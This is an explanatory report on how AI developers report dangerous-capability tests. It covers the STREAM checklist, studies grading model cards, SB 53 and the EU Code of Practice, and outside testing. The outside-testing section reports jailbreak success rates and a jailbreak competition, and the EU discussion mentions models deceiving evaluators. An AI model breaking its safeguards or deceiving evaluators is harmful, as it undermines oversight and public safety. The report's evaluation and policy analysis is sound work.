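The index gives the date on which Google published or last updated each card, so it cannot always show what was public at launch. For example, it lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under June 27, 2025, and does not mention the thin first card from April or the fuller one from May. The index does show that the Gemini 3.5 Flash card existed by July, because that card was last updated in May.

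Page counts are a worse guide, because much of the Gemini 4 Argon report covers training, monitoring and alignment, so its length can't be compared with that of a report on dangerous capabilities alone. The space given to each assessment doesn't reflect the importance of its verdict either. Google spends about 11 pages assessing whether the model reached the CCL for manipulation and only about two on the equivalent cyber assessment, although cyber is one of the two areas where it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Persuasion studies take more space to report because they have many conditions and measures to describe, while a cyber result such as "12 of 12" fits on one line.

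A very low count can reveal a thin document, such as Meta's single page on Llama 4's dangerous capabilities, but a high count shows only that there was room for evidence. Anthropic gave the two cut-offs for its uplift trial, 2.8 and 5 times, in less than a sentence, and they let readers check a verdict for themselves. Google could make the weapons row for Gemini 3.7 Flash much easier to check by adding no more than a line or two with the average score, the number of experts who succeeded and the score that would have reached the CCL.

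## STREAM: a checklist for reporting evaluations

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of facts developers should report about their tests for dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025.

STREAM's eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. Three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. They revised the merged checklist after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also scored two recent model cards with a near-final version, to see whether different readers would give similar scores.

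### The criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a card must give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The score that would show a dangerous capability to be present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and how far the graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and limits on computing effort |
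| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the score and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, and how long they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the verdict |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, one set applies if people graded the test and another if a model did. A single test is therefore normally subject to at most 23 criteria.

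A model card earns half a point on a criterion for meeting the minimum and one full point for meeting the further requirements as well. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion that applies.

The information also has to be in the card itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts and the card leaves them out, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card did, the card gets no credit for them. Even when the paper is public, few readers will look it up, and those who do may find that the developer used a different version of the test.

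Model cards seldom discuss how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release, or whether they disagreed about them. Two of the criteria on interpretation require developers to disclose this information. In one of the invented examples that accompany the criteria, three of the eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating, and the card summarises each objection and how the company dealt with it, so a reader would treat the verdict as a close call.

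### From an inadequate entry to a full one

This table uses the criterion on uncertainty and number of runs to show how the grading works. Its last entry comes from the standard, and the others are shortened versions of that entry.

| Entry in the card | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 47.3%." | 0 | No measure of uncertainty |
| "The model scored 47.3%, averaged over 10 runs." | 0 | The number of runs counts only once the minimum is met |
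| "The model scored 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1–52.5%)." | 0.5 | Meets the minimum, but omits the number of runs |
| "The model scored 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1–52.5%), averaged over 10 full runs." | 1 | Complete |

If a card gives a confidence interval, it must also give the confidence level. For example, Anthropic did not explain the "±" in the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, and its possible meanings give very different ranges.

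A score can vary because the model answers the same questions differently on another run, or because the test happens to contain questions that suit the model. McCaslin and colleagues let developers choose the measure of uncertainty, and even the full entry in their example appears to cover only the first source of variation. Elsewhere they report a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same model's scores. With 10 runs, that implies a margin of 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or about 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 in the entry.

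The second source can matter more. Suppose the test had 48 questions, as another of the examples does. The margin of error from the choice of questions could then be as large as

1.96 × √(0.473 × 0.527/48) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, nearly three times the published margin. Running the same 48 questions more often would not reduce it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, avoids this problem by defining the interval as the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with a different set of similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the guide gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. STREAM would be stronger if it required developers to specify which kind of variation their interval covers.

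### Three detailed cards measured against STREAM

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to compare the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose one public frontier model card from each of three companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. The sample was favourable, because some other developers had published no card for their main model or too little to compare. All three cards predated STREAM, so their writers could not have used it.

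For most tests, two analysts graded the card separately and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three authors then met to settle each grade, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

The table gives the best-reported test in each card. The totals differ because different criteria apply to different tests.

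| Card | Best-reported test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, tied with questions on weapons-related biology and chemistry | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also took the best reporting on each criterion from any test in any of the cards. That reporting fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven.

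The pooled result suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. The Gemini card gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology test but no human baseline. The o3 and Opus 4 cards gave a human baseline for nearly the same test, without labelled confidence intervals. Even a card that matched the best of these cards on each criterion, however, would fully meet only about a third of the criteria.

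Reed and colleagues single out three of the shared gaps:

- **Sample questions.** No card included one, even for private tests such as Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons.
- **Elicitation.** The cards described it in general terms, without the detail needed to judge whether a better method might have raised the score.
- **Conditions for a different verdict.** No card specified what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

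The third gap matters most for checking a verdict. As an example of a good entry, McCaslin and colleagues invent a rule that moves a model to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and another is beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks.

A reader could apply such a rule to Claude Opus 4's results. Opus 4 would have met the first condition, because the gain in Anthropic's uplift trial was 38 percentage points. It would probably have met the second, because it beat experts on one virology test and reached human level on three laboratory biology tests. The reader would then know that meeting one more condition would change the verdict, and would look for the results on the other three. The rule's numbers are illustrative, but nobody could do this with Anthropic's actual decision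 because the company published no rule for combining its tests.

For full credit, a developer must also disclose whether it registered its conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible outside party. This makes it harder to change the conditions after seeing the scores. Developers may reasonably object that the science is too young for fixed rules. Reed and colleagues accept this, so they ask only for an indicative set of results and expect companies to revise their interpretations as they learn more.

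The study has some weaknesses. Its three authors all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some entries differently. The main text doesn't say how often the two analysts agreed, although STREAM requires developers to report this when people grade a test. Three cards from one spring are too few to describe the whole industry, and the authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

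### Good reporting of a bad test

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of testing. A developer could receive full marks for perfectly describing an irrelevant, badly run test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade is still useful because it means outsiders can find flaws in the testing.

The number of criteria met is also a crude summary, because every criterion has the same weight. Stating how many questions a test contained adds as much to the total as disclosing what would have changed the verdict. Two cards could both meet 11 criteria even if only one lets a reader check anything important, so the individual grades are more informative than the total.

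Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. The paper suggests that much of it would also apply to cyber attacks and AI research, but it was not written for those areas. It also excludes two methods that biology verdicts now rely on heavily, questioning by experts and uplift trials. For example, Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its higher weapons threshold depended heavily on exercises with human participants. A perfect STREAM score for the card's benchmarks would not have covered most of the evidence for that judgement.

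McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. Several interviewees found that participants often used the AI less than researchers expected, for instance because they didn't know they could upload a photograph of a failed experiment. A trial of untrained participants could therefore understate what a practised user would gain. The paper recommends disclosing participants' training and previous experience, which models they used, and whether safeguards were on.

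*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses this gap more directly. It identifies difficulties that ordinary trial guidelines were not written to handle, such as models that change quickly and participants who differ widely in their skill with AI.

### Automated scoring

Grading a card with STREAM takes a lot of expert time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) describes a much cheaper method. Its software searches the web for a model's public documents and passes what it finds to three language models. Each one labels the information on a topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

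The results look far better than those from STREAM. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI each scored about 80%. xAI reached this level even though it had published no capability threshold to compare its models' biology scores against.

The Atlas and STREAM measure different things. The Atlas covers topics from training data to energy use, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks account for only 5% of the total score, the same as a description of the model's main intended uses. A developer could publish nothing about these risks and still score 95%. Unlike STREAM, the Atlas also gives credit for information scattered across blog posts and technical papers.

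A label of "detailed" doesn't show that a reader could check a verdict, because a long passage about biology tests might get that label without giving a baseline, a confidence interval or a cut-off. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing their software's labels with human judgements, so it is hard to know how often the three models label a passage "detailed" just because it is long. The Atlas is useful for finding topics that a developer has ignored, especially across hundreds of models that no expert panel will review.

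### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers leave information out for four main reasons: it may be dangerous, it may spoil the test, it may help competitors, or they may not have time to write it up.

The most serious risk in reporting evaluations is that a published question about making a pathogen more dangerous, or a good answer to it, could teach an attacker something. Even an otherwise harmless report can draw attention to a method of attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three tiers to manage these risks.

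| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Models tested, sample tasks, human baselines, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted governments, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

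The tier can change with the result. For example, if a test exposes a weakness that attackers could exploit, even the model's name may have to stay private.

These tiers support several of STREAM's requirements. The Forum recommends publishing one sample question for each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, and considers human baselines unlikely to add to the risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, so the missing sample questions in their 2025 cards are hard to attribute to an industry view that such questions are too dangerous to publish.

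Elicitation is more contentious. STREAM requires a detailed account of it for full credit, while the Forum puts it in the second tier because the details might show attackers how to get more out of a model. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted it to be public, but they did not reach a consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the general approach or the number of hours spent, which would at least let readers tell a brief effort from a long one.

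The Forum's approach to interpretation is harder to defend. Under its tiers, a developer may publish a score and a risk level but share the detailed reasoning that connects them only with trusted insiders. OpenAI's card for o3 also left readers largely without that reasoning. Some of it may be hazardous to publish, particularly if it identifies the step at which most attackers fail, but a cut-off score alone reveals much less.

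The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness about tests when the verdict is "not reached", meaning the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details of the test to check that claim, and the details are less likely to help anyone misuse the model. Secrecy is easier to justify if the model has crossed a threshold. This argument seems right, though it depends on the verdict being correct. If weak elicitation has hidden a real ability, the published details could help someone else find it.

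The second reason for secrecy is that published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. ISED recommends withholding much of any test, since developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. This is a good reason not to release a whole test, but Reed and colleagues point out that releasing a single example poses much less risk.

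Commercial secrecy mainly affects elicitation, because a method that improves a model's performance on a biology test may also be valuable in a product. Companies are unlikely to disclose such methods, and STREAM does not require them to.

Safety teams often have little time to write reports because they finish their work just before a release. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and found, when they wrote their own examples, that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A competent team will already have recorded most of the facts, such as the number of runs or the graders' qualifications. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for omitting these facts than for not running a new baseline study. STREAM does not require such a study if the developer explains why there is none.

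### Redaction with attestation

STREAM addresses the first three reasons by letting the developer redact sensitive details from the card. The developer gives those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the card. The card then receives the same credit as if it had published the details.

One of STREAM's examples is a test question with the pathogen's name and the dangerous trait blacked out. A reader can still see that the question calls for a long laboratory protocol with several distinct parts, and the card states that it is of about average difficulty for the test. An outside biologist could use these details to form some idea of what a high score means.

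Under STREAM, the outside partners who received Anthropic's complete assessment of Claude Opus 4 would also have had to make a statement about what they saw, because sharing information privately is not enough. Requiring such a statement would also improve the Forum's second tier, which lets experts examine the evidence but gives the public no way to learn what they concluded.

Readers of an attestation still have to trust somebody. Its value depends on the outside party's expertise, its reliance on the developer for money or access, and how specific its statement is. "We reviewed the elicitation methods" is much weaker than "we reviewed the prompts, tools and computing limits for all six tests and found no obvious way to raise the scores". STREAM requires the statement to be relevant to the missing information but does not prescribe its wording, so a vague statement might earn full credit.

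### Uptake and alternatives

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard "version 1" and expected to revise it. Papers from May and June 2026 still cite the original, which suggests no new version had replaced it by then.

It is unclear whether any developer has adopted the template, but OpenAI's and Meta's newer cards come closer to what it recommends. STREAM may not have caused these changes, and xAI's reversal on human baselines shows how easily developers can undo voluntary improvements.

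Government bodies have also been writing guidance. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft voluntary practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, these cover how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It recommends that testers record each change they make to their prompts and its effect on the score, which would help readers judge elicitation. But it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it doesn't explain how to get from a score to a verdict.

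Other templates cover things that STREAM omits. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on the background to an evaluation and the reasons for its design, which developers can add to their existing cards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary sheet with a link for challenging the developer's claims, a named team to respond, and published deadlines. A card can comply fully with STREAM without giving readers a way to challenge errors.

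*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents the most ambitious alternative to STREAM. It argues that asking developers to fill in more forms duplicates work and that such forms have rarely caught on. Its system instead collects published results automatically and marks what is missing. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The typical benchmark's documentation contained only 10.7% of the recommended information. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside group supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developer supplied none.

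These figures cover AI testing in general, and most of the benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons. A missing setting also matters less to a safety verdict than a missing cut-off. But settings are still worth reporting. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in just over half of them the scores differed by more than 5%, enough for the system to flag them. A model that falls just below a threshold in its developer's tests could land above it with another team's setup.

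Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, which avoids rewarding developers who write for the score and lets their automated system handle far more results than human graders could. STREAM puts more pressure on a developer because it defines a complete report and identifies each criterion the developer failed to meet. The automated system could find missing settings across thousands of results, while experts use STREAM on the few tests that determine whether a company releases a model.

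## California and European Union law: what must be published and what goes only to regulators

STREAM is voluntary, but California and the European Union now have rules on what developers must disclose about dangerous capabilities. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The EU's code of practice calls for much more, including test results, elicitation methods and sample answers, but developers send these to a regulator and may publish very little. A bare verdict would clearly not meet the EU's requirements for reporting to the regulator, though a verdict with a few added sentences might meet the publication requirements in both places.

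### California: summaries for everyone

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as enacted. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

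When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps it took to follow the framework

A model card that contains this information is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says New York's similar law requires the summaries from all frontier developers, but the text of both laws requires them only from large ones.

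The report is due no later than the release. Under the act, a model is released once third parties can use it for anything other than developing or evaluating it. A public "preview" meets this definition, which would settle the 2025 argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Early access for selected users, such as the cyber defenders who got Gemini 4 Argon first, is less clear. Defenders who patch software with a model are using it rather than evaluating it, so a report would seem to be due when they get access.

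The act's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the scope of many safety frameworks. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns help for human attackers, so on a literal reading a developer could leave a verdict like that out of its report, along with any verdict on manipulation.

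### Is a verdict a "result"?

The act does not define "summary" or "results". It also doesn't mention scores, baselines, elicitation, attempts or statistical uncertainty.

A developer could argue that a risk assessment ends in a judgement about risk, so a verdict of "not reached" is its result. The act supports this argument because it says developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee also said the bill takes a "very light-touch approach".

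On the other hand, the legislature wrote that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting". It also told courts to interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes. A verdict without supporting evidence is hard to describe as objective reporting, so the better reading seems to be that the act requires more than a verdict. But a developer might meet that requirement with one headline score per risk, which may not tell readers much. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro's hacking tests, a score of 11 out of 12 left a lot unresolved.

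California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the state's early choices. That detail matters for verdicts too, because even a long summary is of little use if the framework never explains the threshold. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". The framework xAI put into effect in June 2026 refers to thresholds without defining them, and it is unclear whether that satisfies the law.

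### Redactions, misleading statements and penalties

A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These conditions apply to redactions, which may not cover everything a summary omits. A developer that writes a full account of its tests but blacks out a score must explain the redaction, while one that writes a short summary without the score can argue that it redacted nothing. The law may therefore burden developers more for publishing a detailed card with a few redactions than for publishing a thin one.

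SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer may not mislead people about whether it followed its framework. A verdict of "not reached" would clearly be a problem if staff had concluded the opposite. It is less clear whether a true verdict is misleading if it omits an important warning. Google left the cyber alert out of the introduction to its Gemini 2.5 report but mentioned it elsewhere in the document. A card that never mentioned such an alert would be easier to challenge as misleading, but outsiders would be less likely to know about the alert.

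Employees might know whether a verdict published without supporting data is justified. The act protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report violations to the state attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions may be a more effective check on such a verdict than anything the public can do with the model card.

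Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, which could make some voluntary promises enforceable. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI promised to publish the reasoning behind deployment decisions. A company that includes such a promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53 is legally required to honour it, but can drop the promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

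California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The act requires no equivalent filing for the tests behind a public release, so regulators may initially see only the published model card.

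Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which could reveal that a verdict was wrong, but the law defines these narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who sponsored a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called that a mistake.

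### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can meet these obligations by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must comply with the Act in some other way.

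Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

| Subject | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Results | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks |
| Methods | The tests and tasks, and how the developer ran and scored them |
| Baselines | Comparisons with people where applicable, and between model versions and test settings |
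| Elicitation | How the developer drew out the model's abilities |
| Samples | At least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks |
| Verdict | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Outside testing | Any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason none took part |

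A developer could not meet these requirements by reporting only a verdict. The Model Report would also include sample questions and conditions that would undermine the conclusion, two of the things Reed and colleagues found missing from all three cards they graded.

The chapter requires developers to describe their elicitation and also sets a standard for it. They must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. They must put in at least as much effort as the relevant attackers would, and give the model tools that match what its users are likely to have. Barnett and Thiergart wanted testers to be better than any likely attacker at finding dangerous uses, so the Code's minimum leaves less room for error than their proposal.

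The requirements on uncertainty are looser. Developers must explain their uncertainties about how people will use the model, and their safety margin must allow for problems such as weak elicitation. Evaluations must also be rigorous, and the glossary gives sample size, statistical significance and repeated runs as ways to show this. But the list of required contents doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of attempts. The AI Office could reasonably treat both as part of explaining how a test worked, though a developer might disagree.

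Thresholds could also be disputed. For the main risks, including weapons and cyber attacks, the chapter requires "measurable" risk tiers based on what a model can do. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, a model reaches one of the cyber tiers if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A reader could check a result against that tier, though METR doesn't present its tiers as sufficient for safety. Google's cyber CCL depends on "sufficient" help and "severe" harm, and it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept that wording as measurable.

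### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The developer must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must provide an interim version in the meantime that gives its reasons for going ahead. The interim version doesn't have to include the full test results, so even the regulator could lack some of the evidence for the developer's verdict for about three weeks after launch.

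The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the chapter doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and a developer could argue that a verdict is such a description.

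The Code doesn't require a public summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. Google used similar reasoning when it based its verdict for Gemini 3 Flash on tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Under the Code, the AI Office would see the justification for that comparison, but the public might not.

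This division makes outside comparisons difficult. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' elicitation practices with the Code's standard. A comparison based on public documents can show that a company has published little about elicitation, but not that it has told the AI Office too little.

Confidential reporting lets a regulator read dangerous test questions and commercially valuable methods that no company would put in a model card. But the chapter has no step in which the AI Office publicly confirms that it has read the evidence and found it adequate. When readers see "not reached" in a public card, they can therefore infer from the existence of a detailed private report only that a regulator had the chance to object.

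The value of that chance depends on the regulator's powers and staff. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. Its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. With access to a model, a regulator can run its own tests, which goes well beyond checking whether a document is long enough. The experts who led the chapter's drafting warned in July 2025 that the AI Office needed many more people, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

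Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to extracts from the Commission's website reproduced on AI for Less Suffering, a site that collects material on AI policy. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which requires measurable tiers for the main risks. The commitment could matter most for xAI because its public framework has no numerical limits.

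### New York's additions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to it in March 2026. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the same four summaries as California's law, with the same rules on redaction and misleading statements.

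The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs from California's law in small ways that could help readers. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. That would make undefined thresholds harder to defend. Penalties under the New York act rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

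The most important difference may be the power to make new rules. A new state office is allowed to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). It could conceivably use this power to require baselines or cut-off scores without new legislation.

Illinois has gone further with a new law that requires large developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

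### Testing one sentence against each duty

Suppose a large developer releases a covered model and publishes one sentence about its dangerous capabilities: "The model did not reach the critical capability level."

| Duty | Is the sentence enough? | How clear is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| California: summarise the risk assessments | No, it describes no assessment | Fairly clear |
| California: summarise the results | Possibly | Open, because "results" has no definition |
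| California: summarise outside evaluators' involvement | No | Clear |
| California: avoid materially misleading statements | Yes, if it is true and omits no important warning | Depends on the facts |
| EU: Model Report for the AI Office | No, it lacks the results, methods, samples and reasoning | Clear |
| EU: public summary, if one is necessary | Not by itself, because the summary must also describe safeguards | Open on how much detail the results need |
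| New York, from 2027: the same summaries as California | No, for the same reasons | Open on "results", but the state can add requirements |

The sentence fails in California mainly because the disclosure omits other required subjects. The developer could add that it used automated tests and expert questioning to assess the model for weapons and autonomous cyber attacks, that one outside group also tested it, and that existing safeguards remain in place. The disclosure would then address all four subjects without giving any numbers, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that "results" means more than a verdict.

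The same developer would have to give the AI Office the scores, explain how it obtained them and justify its safety margin. Since it would already have done that work, lack of time would be a weak reason for leaving the scores out of the public card.

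## Tests by outside organisations: what they can confirm that a document cannot

Even the full Model Report that developers send to the EU's AI Office is their own account of their own tests. Outside organisations check such accounts in three main ways.

| Check | What it can confirm | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a public test on the released model | The published score is about right | Private questions, refusals, missing test settings |
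| Testing before release with special access | Different tests, run by different people, point to the same conclusion | Later changes to the model, limits on what the developer shares |
| Inspecting internal evidence | The public verdict matches what the developer knows | Redactions, a narrow scope, limits on talking to staff |

All three take the developer's threshold as given. Whether a high score corresponds to real danger is a separate question, and some of the best evidence on it comes from a laboratory trial with novices.

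### Repeating a test on the released model

Anyone can put a benchmark's published questions to a released model, but the model may refuse to answer questions about weapons. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its knowledge tests for that reason. Outsiders usually can't turn off a model's safeguards, so a low score may show only that the safeguards work.

Models with downloadable weights are the exception. Anyone with enough computing power could have trained Llama 4 to stop refusing and then tested it on the WMDP questions, which are public. This would have produced some of the scores Meta left out.

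An outside organisation also needs the developer's settings to repeat a test fairly, because differences in method can produce large gaps in scores. SecureBio's virology score for o3 was 15 percentage points below OpenAI's because SecureBio used a harder question format. METR's RE-Bench score for an older Claude Sonnet was more than double Anthropic's, probably because METR used better elicitation. Neither gap suggests that anyone misreported a result.

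Of the public records of outside tests on released models considered here, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the most systematic. Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes every result. By early December 2026 the tracker covered 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

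| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, ten attempts would have a 25% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and a 47% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Readers can rarely compare developers' own refusal rates this way, because each company chooses its own requests and attackers.

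Averages can hide the most capable attackers, though. Gray Swan also runs public competitions to find new jailbreaks. In one set of results, 1,179 of 4,508 participants got a model to break its rules at least once. They did so 157,308 times in all, an average of about 133 times each.

The tracker doesn't replicate any result in a model card, and nobody else can rerun its tests, because Gray Swan keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data. Its weapons benchmarks measure safeguards, so they can support or undermine a developer's claim that a dangerous model is safe to release, as Google claimed for Gemini 4 Argon, but a low break rate can't show that a model is below a capability threshold.

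### Testing before release

Some outside groups get early access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards off. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such arrangements going back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined long autonomous tasks, deception, cyber attacks and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI lets these teams use their own methods and reach their own conclusions.

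Outside tests, such as those by Google's outside testers, can support a developer's conclusion without confirming that the developer ran its own tests properly. If two groups using different questions reach the same conclusion, a flaw in one set of questions is less likely to explain it.

SecureBio's pre-release biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, produced mixed results that matched the pattern in OpenAI's own. This agreement makes it more believable that Astra was not a great advance in biology. It is weaker support for OpenAI's verdict that Astra was below Critical, because a model can reach a threshold through a small improvement if its predecessor was already close.

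SecureBio has published its terms for this work. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, it discloses which versions it received, and it must also state when its access was too limited to assess something important.

SecureBio also checks whether a model has seen the questions before. It keeps a "holdout" set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. If a model answered 60% of the shared tasks correctly but only 45% of equally difficult holdout tasks, leaked questions would be a likely explanation, and the 60% would overstate the model's ability. SecureBio also withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers and gives them only summary statistics, so they can't train a model to do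 well on particular tasks. The drawback, as with Gray Swan's tracker, is that readers can't inspect the questions.

Developers sometimes cover the costs of SecureBio's assessments. SecureBio discloses the funding and refuses any payment that depends on the results. This doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because an evaluator may still want to be invited back.

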